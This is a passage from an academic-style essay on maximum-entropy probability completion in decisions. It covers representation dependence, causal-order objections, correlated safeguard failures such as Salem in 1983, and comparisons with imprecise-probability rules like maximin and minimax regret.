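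A 2005 NASA paper titled *Generalized Maximum Entropy* proposes keeping the uncertainty in a mean estimated from a sample by giving the mean a probability distribution, which narrows as the sample grows. The completed probabilities are then uncertain too. For 20 tosses averaging 4.5, the standard error is about 0.34. The bet becomes worth taking at a mean of about 4.44, well within one standard error of 4.5, so the decision maker can at least see that the data are not enough to determine whether to take it. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* likewise allows constraints that hold only to within some tolerance.

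### Choosing which truths to tell

Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, argue that minimising relative entropy is deceptive in a wide class of cases. Roughly, a way of updating is deceptive if an informant can know in advance which way the truth will move the listener's probabilities. The informant can then exploit the listener. Gaifman and Vasudevan argue that rational degrees of belief must not be open to such deception.

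Suppose a stallholder has a die that lands only on 4 and 5, equally often. He sells tickets for 0.38 that pay 1 if the next toss is a 1 or a 6, so they never pay. A customer who knows nothing about the die values a ticket at 1/3 and doesn't buy one. The stallholder then tells her, truthfully, that the die has a mean of 4.5. She maximises entropy given that mean, values the ticket at 0.40, and buys one, losing 0.38.

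Selective reporting can also mislead someone who conditions, if she ignores why she heard one fact and not another. But the stallholder doesn't need to be selective about the mean, because reporting any mean other than 3.5 would have raised the customer's valuation. That can't happen to a listener who conditions correctly on honest answers to a fixed question. If some possible answers would raise her valuation, others must lower it.

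An informant who can also choose the question has more ways to influence the decision. An officer who wants Judy to fire her flare can report how the Red territory divides. If he wants her to keep it, he can instead report a 3-to-1 split within Blue territory, which lowers the probability of Blue to 0.467. If both splits are 3 to 1 and he reports both, the probability of Blue returns to 0.5 and she keeps the flare. All three reports are true, and none is evidence about which territory she is in.

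## Does the decision depend on how the problem is described or on what causes what?

A maximum-entropy completion depends on how the decision maker lists the possibilities, so it can change without new information. Suppose a closed box holds an object that is red, blue or green, and a ticket costing 0.40 pays 1 if the object is red. If she lists the states as "red" and "not red", the completion gives red a probability of 1/2, and she buys the ticket. If she lists all three colours, it gives red a probability of 1/3, and she declines.

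Using a two-state list for whichever colour is on offer would be worse. She would pay 0.40 each for tickets on red, blue and green. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she would spend 1.20 to get back 1.

The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Their entropy is usually defined as minus the integral of p ln p, which is greatest for an even spread of probability if the range is the only constraint. Suppose the side of a square panel is between 1 and 3 metres, so its area is between 1 and 9 square metres. An even spread over sides is not an even spread over areas, so the probability that the side is below 2 metres, and the area therefore below 4 square metres, depends on which quantity is used.

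| Distribution | Entropy measured over sides | Entropy measured over areas | Probability of a side below 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over sides | 0.69 | 2.03 | 0.500 |
| Even over areas | 0.65 | 2.08 | 0.375 |

Each distribution has the greater entropy when measured in its own unit. Someone who thinks in lengths would pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if the side is below 2 metres, but someone who thinks in areas would not.

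Jaynes's repair was to measure relative entropy from a starting distribution that represents complete ignorance. If she translates that distribution correctly from sides to areas, her answers stay the same. But as Hunter points out, maximum entropy provides no method for finding the distribution. One candidate is spread evenly over the logarithm of the side. It treats sides and areas alike, because the logarithm of the area is twice the logarithm of the side. It gives a probability of 0.63, but nothing she knows about the panel favours it over the other two.

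### Could a different rule avoid this?

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller show that the problem extends well beyond maximum entropy. They consider any rule that selects a non-empty part of a consistent set. The rule's conclusions are whatever holds for every distribution in that part. Maximum entropy selects a single distribution, while the most cautious rule selects the whole set.

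A redescription matches each event in the old list of states with an event in the new one, preserving "or" and "not". It is *faithful* if one event implies another in the new description exactly when it did in the old one. Matching "colourful" with "red, blue or green" is faithful, but matching both "red" and "round" with "ripe" is not, because it would rule out red objects that aren't round. A rule is *representation independent* if its conclusions still hold after every faithful redescription.

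Their theorem covers constraints that only make particular events certain, such as "the object is red, blue or green". It also assumes that the rule works for lists of every finite size from two up, and for any combination of two lists it can handle separately. Under these conditions, if a representation-independent rule concludes that an event's probability is strictly between two numbers, then every distribution consistent with the constraints already puts the probability between those numbers or equal to one of them. If the constraints neither guarantee nor exclude an event, the rule can conclude at most that its probability is greater than 0 and less than 1.

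Suppose a rule's answers don't depend on how the problem is described, and that, given no information, it assigns "colourful" a probability α above zero. If we redescribe "colourful" as "red", red must also have probability α, and the same goes for blue and green. But if we redescribe it as "red, blue or green", the three together must have probability α. If the colours exclude each other, 3α = α, so α can't be above zero. Requiring only a probability of at least α doesn't help, because with enough colours the minimum probabilities add up to more than 1.

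Another theorem shows that a rule cannot be representation independent if it can handle constraints that keep one event's probability within a range and it always treats two subjects as independent when the constraints concern only one of them. This independence default is what gives "white sphere" a probability of 0.18, so any rule that uses it and can handle such constraints can give different answers when the same problem is described differently.

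When the constraints contain probabilities other than 0 and 1, these results do not rule out every representation-independent rule that goes beyond what the constraints imply. Halpern and Koller construct one that turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise keeps the whole consistent set, though there is no reason to use it. They then impose a stronger requirement, that conclusions should not change when someone adds new vocabulary and links it to the old vocabulary without restricting the old. Under mild conditions on the constraints it accepts, a rule that meets this requirement can add almost nothing to what the constraints already imply.

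Halpern and Koller admit that their definition of "faithful" may allow too many redescriptions. In logic with named individuals, "somebody is ill, and so are these hundred named people" counts as a faithful redescription of "somebody is ill", because all hundred names could refer to one person. Most people would want a rule to treat the two statements differently. But the argument about colours uses only ordinary redescriptions, and it is hard to see which of them a better definition should forbid.

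### Which description should she use?

She could let the decision determine the list, and distinguish only the cases that affect her payoff. This works for one decision at a time, but it can fail when several decisions concern the same object, as with the three tickets. The decision also doesn't settle every choice about how to describe the cases. In another of Halpern and Koller's examples, somebody knows that half of all birds fly, and the probability of "bird" depends on a choice of basic terms that few people would notice they had made. If the terms are "bird" and "flies", there are four states, and the completion gives "bird" a probability of 1/2. If they are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three states, because every flying bird is a bird, and the probability is 2/3.

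Another response is to accept the dependence. The words a person chooses may reflect what she believes about the world, and Halpern and Koller note that machine-learning researchers have long regarded some bias as unavoidable. Someone who lists red, blue and green separately may well consider them comparable cases. But Halpern and Koller also imagine two agents who have different sensors and have observed nothing. Both can describe the distance to a tree. If their vocabularies determined their opinions, they would disagree about the distance, and swapping sensors would change their opinions, which seems hard to defend.

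They propose deciding which redescriptions should make no difference and then choosing starting distributions to match. If a rule updates from these by minimising relative entropy, a faithful redescription leaves its answers unchanged exactly when the starting distributions for the two descriptions give every shared event the same probability. Maximum entropy starts from equal probabilities, so its answers stay the same under any redescription that splits every state into the same number of new ones.

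The container's constraints also keep t unchanged under some uneven splits. If the guesser distinguishes ivory from cream, each white combination splits in two and the black ones do not, but t stays at 0.18 because the total for white is already fixed. Suppose instead that the workshop's catalogue lists seven models of black sphere and one model of every other combination. If she uses the models as her states, t falls to 0.085, just below the crossing point of 0.089, so she guesses "black sphere" instead of "white sphere". Seven models may be some evidence that black spheres are common, but t would fall by the same amount if the models differed only in their order numbers.

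Halpern and Koller offer a compromise that starts from every distribution in which the separate features are independent. For the container, all the starting distributions that exclude nothing lead to t = 0.18, however finely she describes colour and shape, as long as she describes them separately. For the object in the box, which has only one feature, the starting distributions leave the probability of red completely open, so the compromise no longer forces a decision about the ticket.

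### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails with probability 0.01 when needed. If both fail, the loss is 1,000. The manager can pay 1 to add a third safeguard that would always prevent the loss.

The completion makes the two failures independent, so joint failure has a probability of 0.0001 and an expected loss of 0.1, and the manager doesn't buy. But the constraints allow any probability of joint failure from 0 to 0.01, and an expected loss of up to 10. Buying is right whenever the probability exceeds 0.001, that is, whenever the second safeguard fails in more than a tenth of the cases where the first does.

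A small amount of dependence is enough to reach that point. If about 9 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, the probability of joint failure is 0.001. A manager who treated every value between 0 and 0.01 as equally likely would use their average, 0.005, and buy the third safeguard. The possible error also grows with the number of safeguards. With three safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01, the completion gives a joint failure probability of one in a million, but the constraints allow up to one in a hundred.

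Redundant safeguards failed together at the Salem nuclear plant in February 1983. Two circuit breakers were supposed to cut power to the reactor's control rods so that the rods would drop in and shut the reactor down. On February 22 and again on February 25, both breakers failed to open when the automatic signal arrived, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. In *Issue 75*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blamed improper maintenance. Its later analysis found that the same fault, a binding latch, had disabled both breakers both times. According to the NRC, the investigation of the first event concentrated on why the operators had stepped in and did not reveal that both breakers had failed. If failures were independent and each breaker failed once in every hundred demands, the chance of both breakers failing on each of two given demands would be 1 in 100 million.

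The regulator had worried about this kind of accident since the mid-1960s. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, recounts that the industry resisted the regulator's efforts to manage the risk, and that the regulator adopted a rule only after failures in 1980 and 1983. In a letter about Salem, the NRC wrote that the industry had given various estimates of the probability that a reactor would fail to shut down, and that NRC staff recognised "substantial uncertainties" in these calculations. This does not prove that anyone had simply multiplied the breakers' failure rates, so Salem is better evidence that independence can easily fail than that assuming it is dangerous.

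When NRC analysts modelled a reactor trip of January 1983 in which one of the two trains of the trip system was out of action, they included a probability that the same cause would disable the other train. The manager can do something similar. If she adds the constraint that the second safeguard fails in at least 20 percent of the cases in which the first does, the completed model gives joint failure a probability of 0.002, and she buys. The constraint also affects what she should buy, since another breaker with the same latch might share the fault. But she has to know that such a constraint is needed, and nothing in the completed model shows that it is.

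### Why facts about an effect change its causes

Maximum entropy can also create dependence where there is none. Let a and b be possible causes of c, and suppose the constraints give only the probability of c for each combination of a and b. These probabilities fix the entropy of c given a and b, which we can write as h(a,b), in natural logarithms. The entropy of the whole model is then

−Σ p(a,b) ln p(a,b) + Σ p(a,b) h(a,b).

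Lagrange's method works here as it did for Jaynes's die, with h(a,b) in place of λn, and gives

p(a,b) = exp(h(a,b)) / Z,

where Z makes the total 1. The completion favours combinations of causes whose effect is hard to predict. This is the formula that made a disease less probable when its symptoms became more predictable, extended to several causes.

Judea Pearl turned this into an objection, which *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* calls the causality problem and traces to his 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, retells the best-known version from Hunter's work. Hunter credits the example to Norman Dalkey. A and B decide independently whether to come to a party. C then phones the host and stays at home if both have accepted. If we know only that all three won't come, seven of the eight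 possible guest lists remain, and maximum entropy makes them equally likely.

| Who comes | C not in the model | C in the model | C in the model, A and B each fixed at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| Only A | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Only B | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.207 |

Suppose A and B both play chess, and the host can rent a chess table for 11 that is worth 50 if both come. Renting it has an expected gain of 1.5 before the host thinks about C and an expected loss of 3.9 afterwards, even though C decides after A and B do and C's decision doesn't affect theirs.

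Specifying the disease's prevalence solved the doctor's problem, but the last column shows that the same remedy isn't enough here. Even when the constraints give A and B their correct separate probabilities, the completion makes them negatively correlated, and renting the table still has an expected loss of 0.6.

*Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* has an example in which a burglary may set off an alarm, and the alarm may prompt Mr. Holmes's daughter to phone him. Holmes knows only how likely she is to phone if she hears the alarm. If that probability is 0.5, the completion gives the alarm a probability of 0.5 of sounding during a burglary. The alarm's probability falls to 0.41 if her probability of phoning is 0.9, and to 1/3 if she always phones. If Holmes would buy a better alarm whenever the alarm's probability was below 0.45, learning that his daughter is reliable would lead him to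 buy one.

The distortion also affects the probability that both safeguards fail, which should not depend on whether damage follows. Suppose the manager adds plant damage to her model, with each safeguard's failure probability still fixed at 0.01. If damage is impossible unless both safeguards fail, and has a probability of one half when they do, the completion nearly doubles the probability of joint failure, from 0.0001 to about 0.0002. If damage is certain when both fail, the probability goes back to 0.0001.

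### Hunter's reply

Hunter answered in 1989 that the constraint had left out part of the story. "C would stay at home if A and B both came" describes how C responds, and it holds whether or not A and B actually come. Hunter represents such statements as probabilities of counterfactuals and shows that maximum entropy then creates no new dependence between the causes.

We can check this by counting. A complete response rule for C specifies whether C would come in each of the four cases for A and B, so there are 16 possible rules. Combining these with the four cases gives 64 equally likely states. C's policy rules out the 8 rules in which C comes when both A and B do. That leaves 8 rules for each of the four cases, or 32 states in total, so A and B both come with probability 8/32, or 1/4.

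Suppose instead that a neighbour says truthfully after the party that the three of them did not all come. This rules out only the 8 states in which all three actually came. A and B both came in 8 of the remaining 56 states, which gives a probability of 1/7. The right answer is therefore 1/7 if we have learned something about the guest list and 1/4 if we have learned C's policy. Janzing makes the same distinction between knowing an outcome and knowing a mechanism.

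Other defenders make similar arguments. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* reports that counting worlds gives peculiar answers when causal information is represented naively, and that a representation related to Hunter's corrects them. *Understanding the Constraints in Maximum Entropy Methods for Modeling and Inference* (2023) argues that the causal criticisms come from wrongly specified constraints, and that properly formulated models are consistent with causation.

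I'd put the burden where these replies put it, on the constraints.

That is a fair answer to Pearl, but it also requires the decision maker to know whether the table of probabilities for C describes C's policy or a pattern in past guest lists. She needs to know this to write down the right constraint, and she can't tell from the table, which is the same in both cases.

### Maximising in causal order

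A simpler remedy keeps the constraints and changes the order of the calculation. The decision maker first maximises the entropy of the causes, using only what the constraints imply about them. She then holds that distribution fixed and maximises the entropy of the effect given its causes. In the party example, each of the four combinations of A and B coming or staying at home gets probability 1/4. C stays at home if both come, and otherwise comes with probability 1/2. With these probabilities, the host rents the chess table.

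Xiaohai Sun, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed this method in 2006. Their example had a continuous cause and a yes-or-no effect, such as the dose of a drug and recovery. Given only means, variances and the correlation, ordinary maximum entropy makes the distribution of doses a mixture of two bell curves, one for each outcome. Maximising entropy in causal order gives the doses a single bell curve, and the probability of recovery rises or falls smoothly with the dose.

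*Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* proves that the sequential method always agrees with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Ordinary maximum entropy is guaranteed to agree only if the diagram is a tree, in which no variable has more than one direct cause. When some of the probabilities are ranges, the sequential method needs one small maximisation for each variable and each combination of its direct causes. For Holmes, the sequential method keeps the alarm's probability of sounding during a burglary at 0.5, however reliable his daughter is.

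Janzing illustrates the role of direction with a ball that rolls through channels. Four routes connect three openings at the top to three at the bottom. The first opening at the top leads to the second or third at the bottom, and the other two at the top both lead to the first at the bottom.

| What we know | Probability that the ball uses the first opening at the bottom |
|---|---|
| It enters at the top | 2/3 |
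| We don't know the direction | 1/2 |
| It enters at the bottom | 1/3 |

Ordinary maximum entropy gives 1/2 in every case, because it treats the four routes as equally likely. A ball that enters at the top would then use the first opening there half the time, as if having more exits beyond that opening made the ball more likely to take it.

The effect is larger over long sequences. One of Janzing's examples amounts to a machine that never recovers once it breaks. Over ten days there are eleven possible histories, and ordinary maximum entropy makes them equally likely, so the machine works on the first day with probability 10/11. If the model covers only the first day, that probability is 1/2, so adding later days to the model raises it. Maximizing entropy in causal order gives 1/2 in both cases.

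### Is the causal order justified?

*Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* argues that when we reach a variable, its past is settled and its future cannot affect it. Janzing thinks this argument is not enough. The host knows C's policy before A and B decide, so C acting later is no reason to ignore that policy.

Janzing's own argument assumes that a constraint on a cause and its effect comes from two separate mechanisms, one limiting the values of the cause and the other limiting how the effect responds. This rules out cases where someone chooses the cause and the response together to make them fit. Under this assumption, treating all permitted causes and all permitted responses as equally likely gives the causal-order answer, and Jaynes's counting argument extends this to constraints on averages. The argument doesn't apply if we only learned that one particular outcome fell within some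 set. Janzing adds that a simple constraint that excludes nearly all of a huge number of possibilities probably comes from a mechanism, since chance would rarely satisfy it.

This supports the causal order for the party, where C's policy is separate from the other guests' plans. It gives less support when someone manages the whole situation, as a host does by inviting combinations of people who get along.

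*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) draws on Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why. We can infer that planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle, but they do not twinkle because they are near. The paper argues that we can predict the effects of an intervention only if we know why, and that a probability distribution alone does not contain this causal knowledge.

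Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, apply this to programs made of probabilistic rules. They take from Williamson the principle that adding unobserved effects should not alter beliefs, and the remedy of maximising entropy along the causal order. In their example, clouds cause rain and rain makes a road wet. Unlike the party example, it does not show a conflict with ordinary maximum entropy, because its numbers already fix the joint probabilities of clouds and rain.

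The rain example better shows why a decision maker needs to know which way the causal arrows point. The probability of rain is 0.3, and the road is wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. If the walker sees a wet road, the probability of rain rises to 0.79, so she takes her umbrella. If she wet the road herself with a hose, the probability stays at 0.3 and she leaves the umbrella at home. The joint distribution of rain and wet roads is the same in both cases. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) extends the causal-order method to data from interventions such as hosing the road. It describes the output of such methods as a guess, not an estimate of the true distribution.

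### What the causal order leaves open

Even with the causal order, the result depends on how the problem is described. For the machine that never recovers, the probability that it still works on the tenth day is 1 in 1,024 if the model uses days, and about 1 in a million if it uses half-days. Under ordinary maximum entropy, the probability changes much less, from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21.

It also fills gaps in the evidence with the same kind of default. In a network from *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy*, the given ranges allow one conditional probability to be anything from 0.63 to 0.84, and the sequential method returns 0.64. Someone who should act only if the probability is above 0.70 would not act, although most of the range is above 0.70.

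The method sometimes has no solution. Janzing considers two variables with no arrow between them in the causal diagram and a constraint that they always agree. Maximising the entropy of the first variable gives each of its two values a probability of 1/2. Because there is no arrow, the second variable must be independent of the first, so it cannot always agree with it.

The plant manager could face the same difficulty. If her diagram shows two safeguards with nothing connecting them, maximising in causal order gives joint failure a probability of 0.0001, just as ordinary maximum entropy does. If she then learns that the true probability is 0.002, no distribution fits both that probability and the diagram. She has to add to the diagram whatever the safeguards share, such as a maintenance crew, and find out how often it causes both to fail.

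## Is it better to decide from the whole set of distributions?

The plant manager declined the third safeguard because she relied on a single probability of joint failure, 0.0001, although the evidence allowed any value from 0 to 0.01. She could have used the whole range instead. Over that range, declining the safeguard could make her expected loss as much as 9 higher than it needed to be, while buying it could make the loss at most 1 higher. That is a good reason to buy, and it doesn't require her to say how likely joint failure is.

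Several rules work directly with the consistent set in this way. They often disagree with maximum-entropy completion, and with each other.

### What the rival rules choose

Isaac Levi's rule starts by keeping only the E-admissible actions, which for the container are "black sphere" and "white sphere". In *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022) distinguish two readings of such a list: either every action on it is optimal (the strong reading), or these are just the actions that the information gives no grounds to reject (the weak reading). The weak reading fits the guesser better, since one of her two guesses may be far worse than the other.

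Levi adds a second step for choosing between the remaining actions. In Pittarelli's simplified version, the guesser now ignores the probabilities and takes the action whose worst payoff is least bad. She could lose 5 by saying "black sphere" and 50 by saying "white sphere", so she says "black sphere".

The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin prefer *maximin expected utility*, which picks the action whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the guesser can't randomise, that is "black cylinder", with a guaranteed 0.1. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule. In the version for sets of distributions, it scores each action by

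α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how pessimistic she wants to be. At α = 1 this is the maximin rule. For the container, it picks "white sphere" if α is below about 0.71 and "black cylinder" if α is above that. It never picks "black sphere".

*Minimax regret* compares each action with the best one available. At a given t, a guess's regret is the best guess's expected utility minus its own. In the container example, every guess has its largest regret at one end of the range.

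| Guess | Regret at t = 0 | Regret at t = 0.30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black sphere | 0 | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| Black cylinder | 3.9 | 123.6 | 123.6 |
| White sphere | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| White cylinder | 1.7 | 128 | 128 |

"White sphere" has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule picks it. If she can randomise, she can lower the maximum regret to 37.9 by saying "white sphere" 70 percent of the time and "black sphere" otherwise. Maximising her worst-case expected utility is also meant to be cautious, but it would have her say "white sphere" only 2.5 percent of the time.

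The other decisions from earlier sections divide the rules too. E-admissibility leaves two actions open in every one of them.

| Decision | Maximum-entropy completion | Maximin, without mixing | Minimax regret, without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the object | White sphere | Black cylinder | White sphere |
| Umbrella, rain between 0.4 and 0.7 | Tie | Take it | Take it |
| Bet on a six, die averaging 4.5 | Take the bet | Decline | Take the bet |
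| Third safeguard | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |

When a choice between two actions depends on one unknown probability, under minimax regret she acts as if that probability were at the midpoint of its range. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a similar rule, which is to treat a person if the midpoint of the bounds on an unknown quantity is above a threshold. The midpoints are 0.55 for rain, 0.35 for a six and 0.005 for joint failure, and each is above its threshold (0.5, one third and 0.001). So in these cases minimax regret also amounts to acting on one member of the consistent set, the middle one instead of the most even one.

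### Each rival has counterexamples

The maximin choice, "black cylinder", is hard to defend if the guesser can randomise. If she says "black sphere" 95 percent of the time and "white sphere" 5 percent of the time, this mixture is worth 1.3 + 15.25t, while "black cylinder" is worth 0.1 + 11t. The mixture is better by at least 1.2 under every distribution in the set.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* gives a similar example. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and one of six options pays 2.35 however it lands. Maximin picks that option, as does minimax regret without mixing. But choosing at random between two of the other options, in the right proportions, has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever side comes up.

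The same paper describes *maximality*, a weaker test than E-admissibility. It removes an action only if one other action does better under every consistent distribution. In the container example, it removes "white cylinder" because "black sphere" always beats it, but keeps "black cylinder" because no single guess always beats it. An even weaker test compares only each action's range of expected utility, and all four guesses pass it.

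Maximin can also give up a large possible gain for a slightly higher minimum. In one of Pittarelli's examples, one action has an expected utility between 4.8 and 6, and the other between 4.7 and 950. Maximin picks the first because 4.8 is more than 4.7. Hurwicz's rule picks the second unless α is above about 0.9999, but it requires someone to choose α, and the evidence doesn't help with that.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin complain that Levi's rule is too reckless. Pittarelli illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Two actions could each have an expected utility as low as −197, while the expected utility of a third never falls below 0. The third action isn't E-admissible, because at every probability in that range one of the risky ones is better, so Levi's rule rejects it. Someone who doesn't know which risky action is better may well want the safe one.

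They also object that adding an action can change which of the old ones Levi's rule selects. Suppose someone offers the guesser a bigger bet on "black sphere", which wins 80 if she is right and loses 60 if she is wrong. The original "black sphere" guess is now never the best, because the bigger bet beats it when t is below 0.16 and "white sphere" beats it when t is above 0.089. Levi's second step then selects "white sphere", which can lose 50, over the bigger bet, which can lose 60. Adding a bet that she turns down has therefore moved her from a small gamble to a large one.

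Minimax regret has the same problem. Suppose she may also bet on "white cylinder" at the long-shot payoffs, winning 540 if she is right and losing 50 if she is wrong. Each long shot now has a largest regret of 177, since it could be worth −50 when the other is worth 127. "Black cylinder" has a largest regret of 126.9, just below the 127.5 of "black sphere", so minimax regret switches from "white sphere" to "black cylinder". Yet "black cylinder" is never worth more than 3.4, while tossing a fair coin to choose between the two long shots is worth 38.5 at every t. If mixtures are allowed, minimax regret selects the coin toss, but her ranking of the old options still depends on which other options are available.

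Maximum-entropy completion does better on these tests. Its probabilities don't depend on which actions are available, so adding a bet cannot reverse its ranking of the old ones, and it selects "white sphere" with or without the extra bets. The complaint about recklessness still applies, because the method always chooses an E-admissible action and would also reject the safe option. Its rankings can reverse when the list of states changes.

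Supporters of completion can fairly say that some decision has to be made and that the alternatives are no less problematic. This is a reasonable reply to someone who proposes maximin or minimax regret as a general rule. It is weaker against someone who uses the set of consistent distributions to eliminate actions and then admits that the evidence doesn't settle the choice among the rest.

### Tightening the bounds until one action remains

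Pittarelli calls a single estimate "neither necessary nor wise", and these are separate claims. The beach example supports the first, because the beachgoer could rule out going from the bounds on the probability of rain before she had used all her information. With only the first two statements, which put that probability between 0.35 and 0.6, maximum entropy would have given 0.5, a tie between going and staying at home.

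In Pittarelli's second version, the beachgoer also worries about whether the evening trains will run. If she knows only that rain and running trains each have a probability of one half, going to the beach is at best as good as staying at home, and only if it never rains when the trains run. Two more tables relate rain and trains to whether the phones are working. They imply that there is at least a 5 percent chance of both rain and running trains, so she stays at home. Combining these two tables involves 8 unknown probabilities, compared with 48 for the full database, which also covers temperature and humidity.

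Deciding from the whole set is sensible when there is more information to use. But a decision may be due before the bounds show which option is best, as when the last train to the beach is about to leave. Pittarelli suggests then choosing at random, using maximin, or maximising expected utility at the midpoint of the probability interval. The midpoint is itself a single estimate, so such estimates may sometimes be useful.

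The claim that it is unwise to use an estimate depends on how far the maximum-entropy completion can be from the centre of the set of consistent distributions. Pittarelli divides this distance by the greatest distance of any member from the centre, so 0 means the completion is at the centre and 1 means it is at an end of the range. For two features whose separate probabilities are known, the fraction is |2b − 1|, where b is whichever of the two probabilities is closer to one half.

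| Separate probabilities | Range for both together | Centre | Completion | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 0.3, sphere 0.6 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Pittarelli's example, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| Two safeguards, 0.01 each | 0 to 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

If the separate probabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the completion's average distance from the center is one third, compared with one half for a member of the set picked at random. The completion is therefore only somewhat more central than a random pick on average. When both features are very rare, it is almost at the edge.

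The centre has the smallest expected squared error if every member of the set is equally likely to be the true distribution. Jaynes's counting argument gives more weight to members near the completion, and someone who accepts those weights has no reason to prefer the centre. A difference in probability also changes the decision only if it crosses a threshold. The guesser says "white sphere" at both 0.15 and 0.18, whereas the manager buys the safeguard at 0.005 but not at 0.0001.

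### What a single number hides

The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory that keeps the range. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) compares four ways for such systems to represent uncertainty, including ordinary probabilities. He concludes that only *lower and upper previsions* seem general enough for the most common kinds of uncertainty. A lower prevision is the most a person would pay for an uncertain reward, and an upper prevision is the least they would sell it for. For a ticket that pays 1 if the object from the container is a white sphere, the two marginals support a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 0.3. Under the completed model both prices are 0.18, the same as if the person had counted the objects and found that 18 percent were white spheres.

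The main objection to completion from Walley's side of the debate is that a single distribution doesn't show how much information lies behind it. Coolen makes this objection in *A Note on Bayesian Decision Theory with Imprecise Prior Probabilities*, written in 1994 and put online in 2020, and adds that it also makes combining the opinions of several experts difficult.

A medical example in Manski (2026), *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that maximum-entropy completion can hide how narrowly the data limit a probability. Data from three clinicians put a patient's probability of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the probability is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. Maximum entropy gives 0.5 for each clinician separately and also for the three together, even though combining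 the data leaves a range only 0.1 wide.

A decision maker can reply that she will record the range beside the completed number and use the number only to act. That works if she checks the range before deciding whether to act now or find out more first. If she treats t = 0.18 as known, finding out the true t seems worthless, because she would say "white sphere" anyway. But if t is really 0, finding that out would raise her expected utility by 54.

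### When completion and minimax regret agree

Manski, an economist, argues against picking one hypothesis, for simplicity or any other reason, from several that fit the evidence equally well. Stronger assumptions give more definite conclusions but make them less credible. Manski would have the decision maker keep every credible possibility and, in many cases, choose by minimax regret. She could then call her choice "reasonable", but not optimal.

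Golan and Perloff reply that maximum entropy does at least as well as minimax regret by Manski's own standard. Their first comparison concerns missing data. Suppose 80 percent of people answer a yes-or-no survey, and 60 percent of those who answer say yes. The share of all people who would say yes is then between 0.48, if everyone who didn't reply would have said no, and 0.68, if they would all have said yes.

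Under squared loss, the estimate that minimizes the largest possible regret is the midpoint, 0.58. Maximum entropy gives the same number because it splits the missing 20 percent evenly between yes and no. Golan and Perloff prove that the two methods always give the same estimate when there are two possible answers.

The answer that both methods give has a smaller worst-case error than the 60 percent observed among those who replied. If m is the share of answers missing, the midpoint can be wrong by at most m/2, while the average of the observed answers can be wrong by as much as m, so its largest squared error is four times as big. In simulations with samples of 25 to 100 people, Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) found roughly this ratio whenever at least a fifth of the answers were missing.

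Pittarelli had noticed a similar agreement in logic. If P has probability 0.8 and "if P then Q" has probability 0.9, the probability of Q is between 0.7 and 0.9. Maximum entropy gives 0.8, which is also the midpoint of that range. Here too, there is a single unassigned probability, 0.2, to divide between two states.

With more than two possible outcomes, maximum entropy and minimax regret can disagree. Suppose a hospital records 1 for a full recovery, 0.9 for a recovery with minor complications and 0 for a death. Maximum entropy spreads the missing patients evenly over the three outcomes, so their average is 0.63. Minimax regret still uses 0.5, because their true average could be anything from 0 to 1. If the hospital stopped recording minor complications separately, maximum entropy would also give 0.5.

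Golan and Perloff also cite ease of computation as an advantage of maximum entropy, but minimax regret has become easier to compute for sample data. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a method Yata published in 2025 that solves a broad class of such problems exactly. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) notes that recent exact results assume the set of possible states is convex and symmetric about a centre, which won't suit every decision.

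### Scoring the rules against each other

Golan and Perloff's next comparison uses a die with a known average. They complete the model with Shannon's entropy and with three alternatives: logical entropy (which they call least squares), a Rényi entropy with q = 3, and *empirical likelihood*, which maximises the sum of log p. Shannon's entropy has the lowest maximum regret in six of seven simulations.

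However, Golan and Perloff assume that one rule's solution is correct, score the others against it, and repeat this for each rule. The scores therefore don't measure how far each solution is from the probabilities of the simulated die. These are the results for the first simulation, multiplied by 1,000.

| Rule | If empirical likelihood is correct | If Shannon is correct | If logical entropy is correct | If Rényi is correct | Largest |
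|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 0 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Shannon | 0.19 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Logical entropy | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Rényi | 1.10 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.10 |

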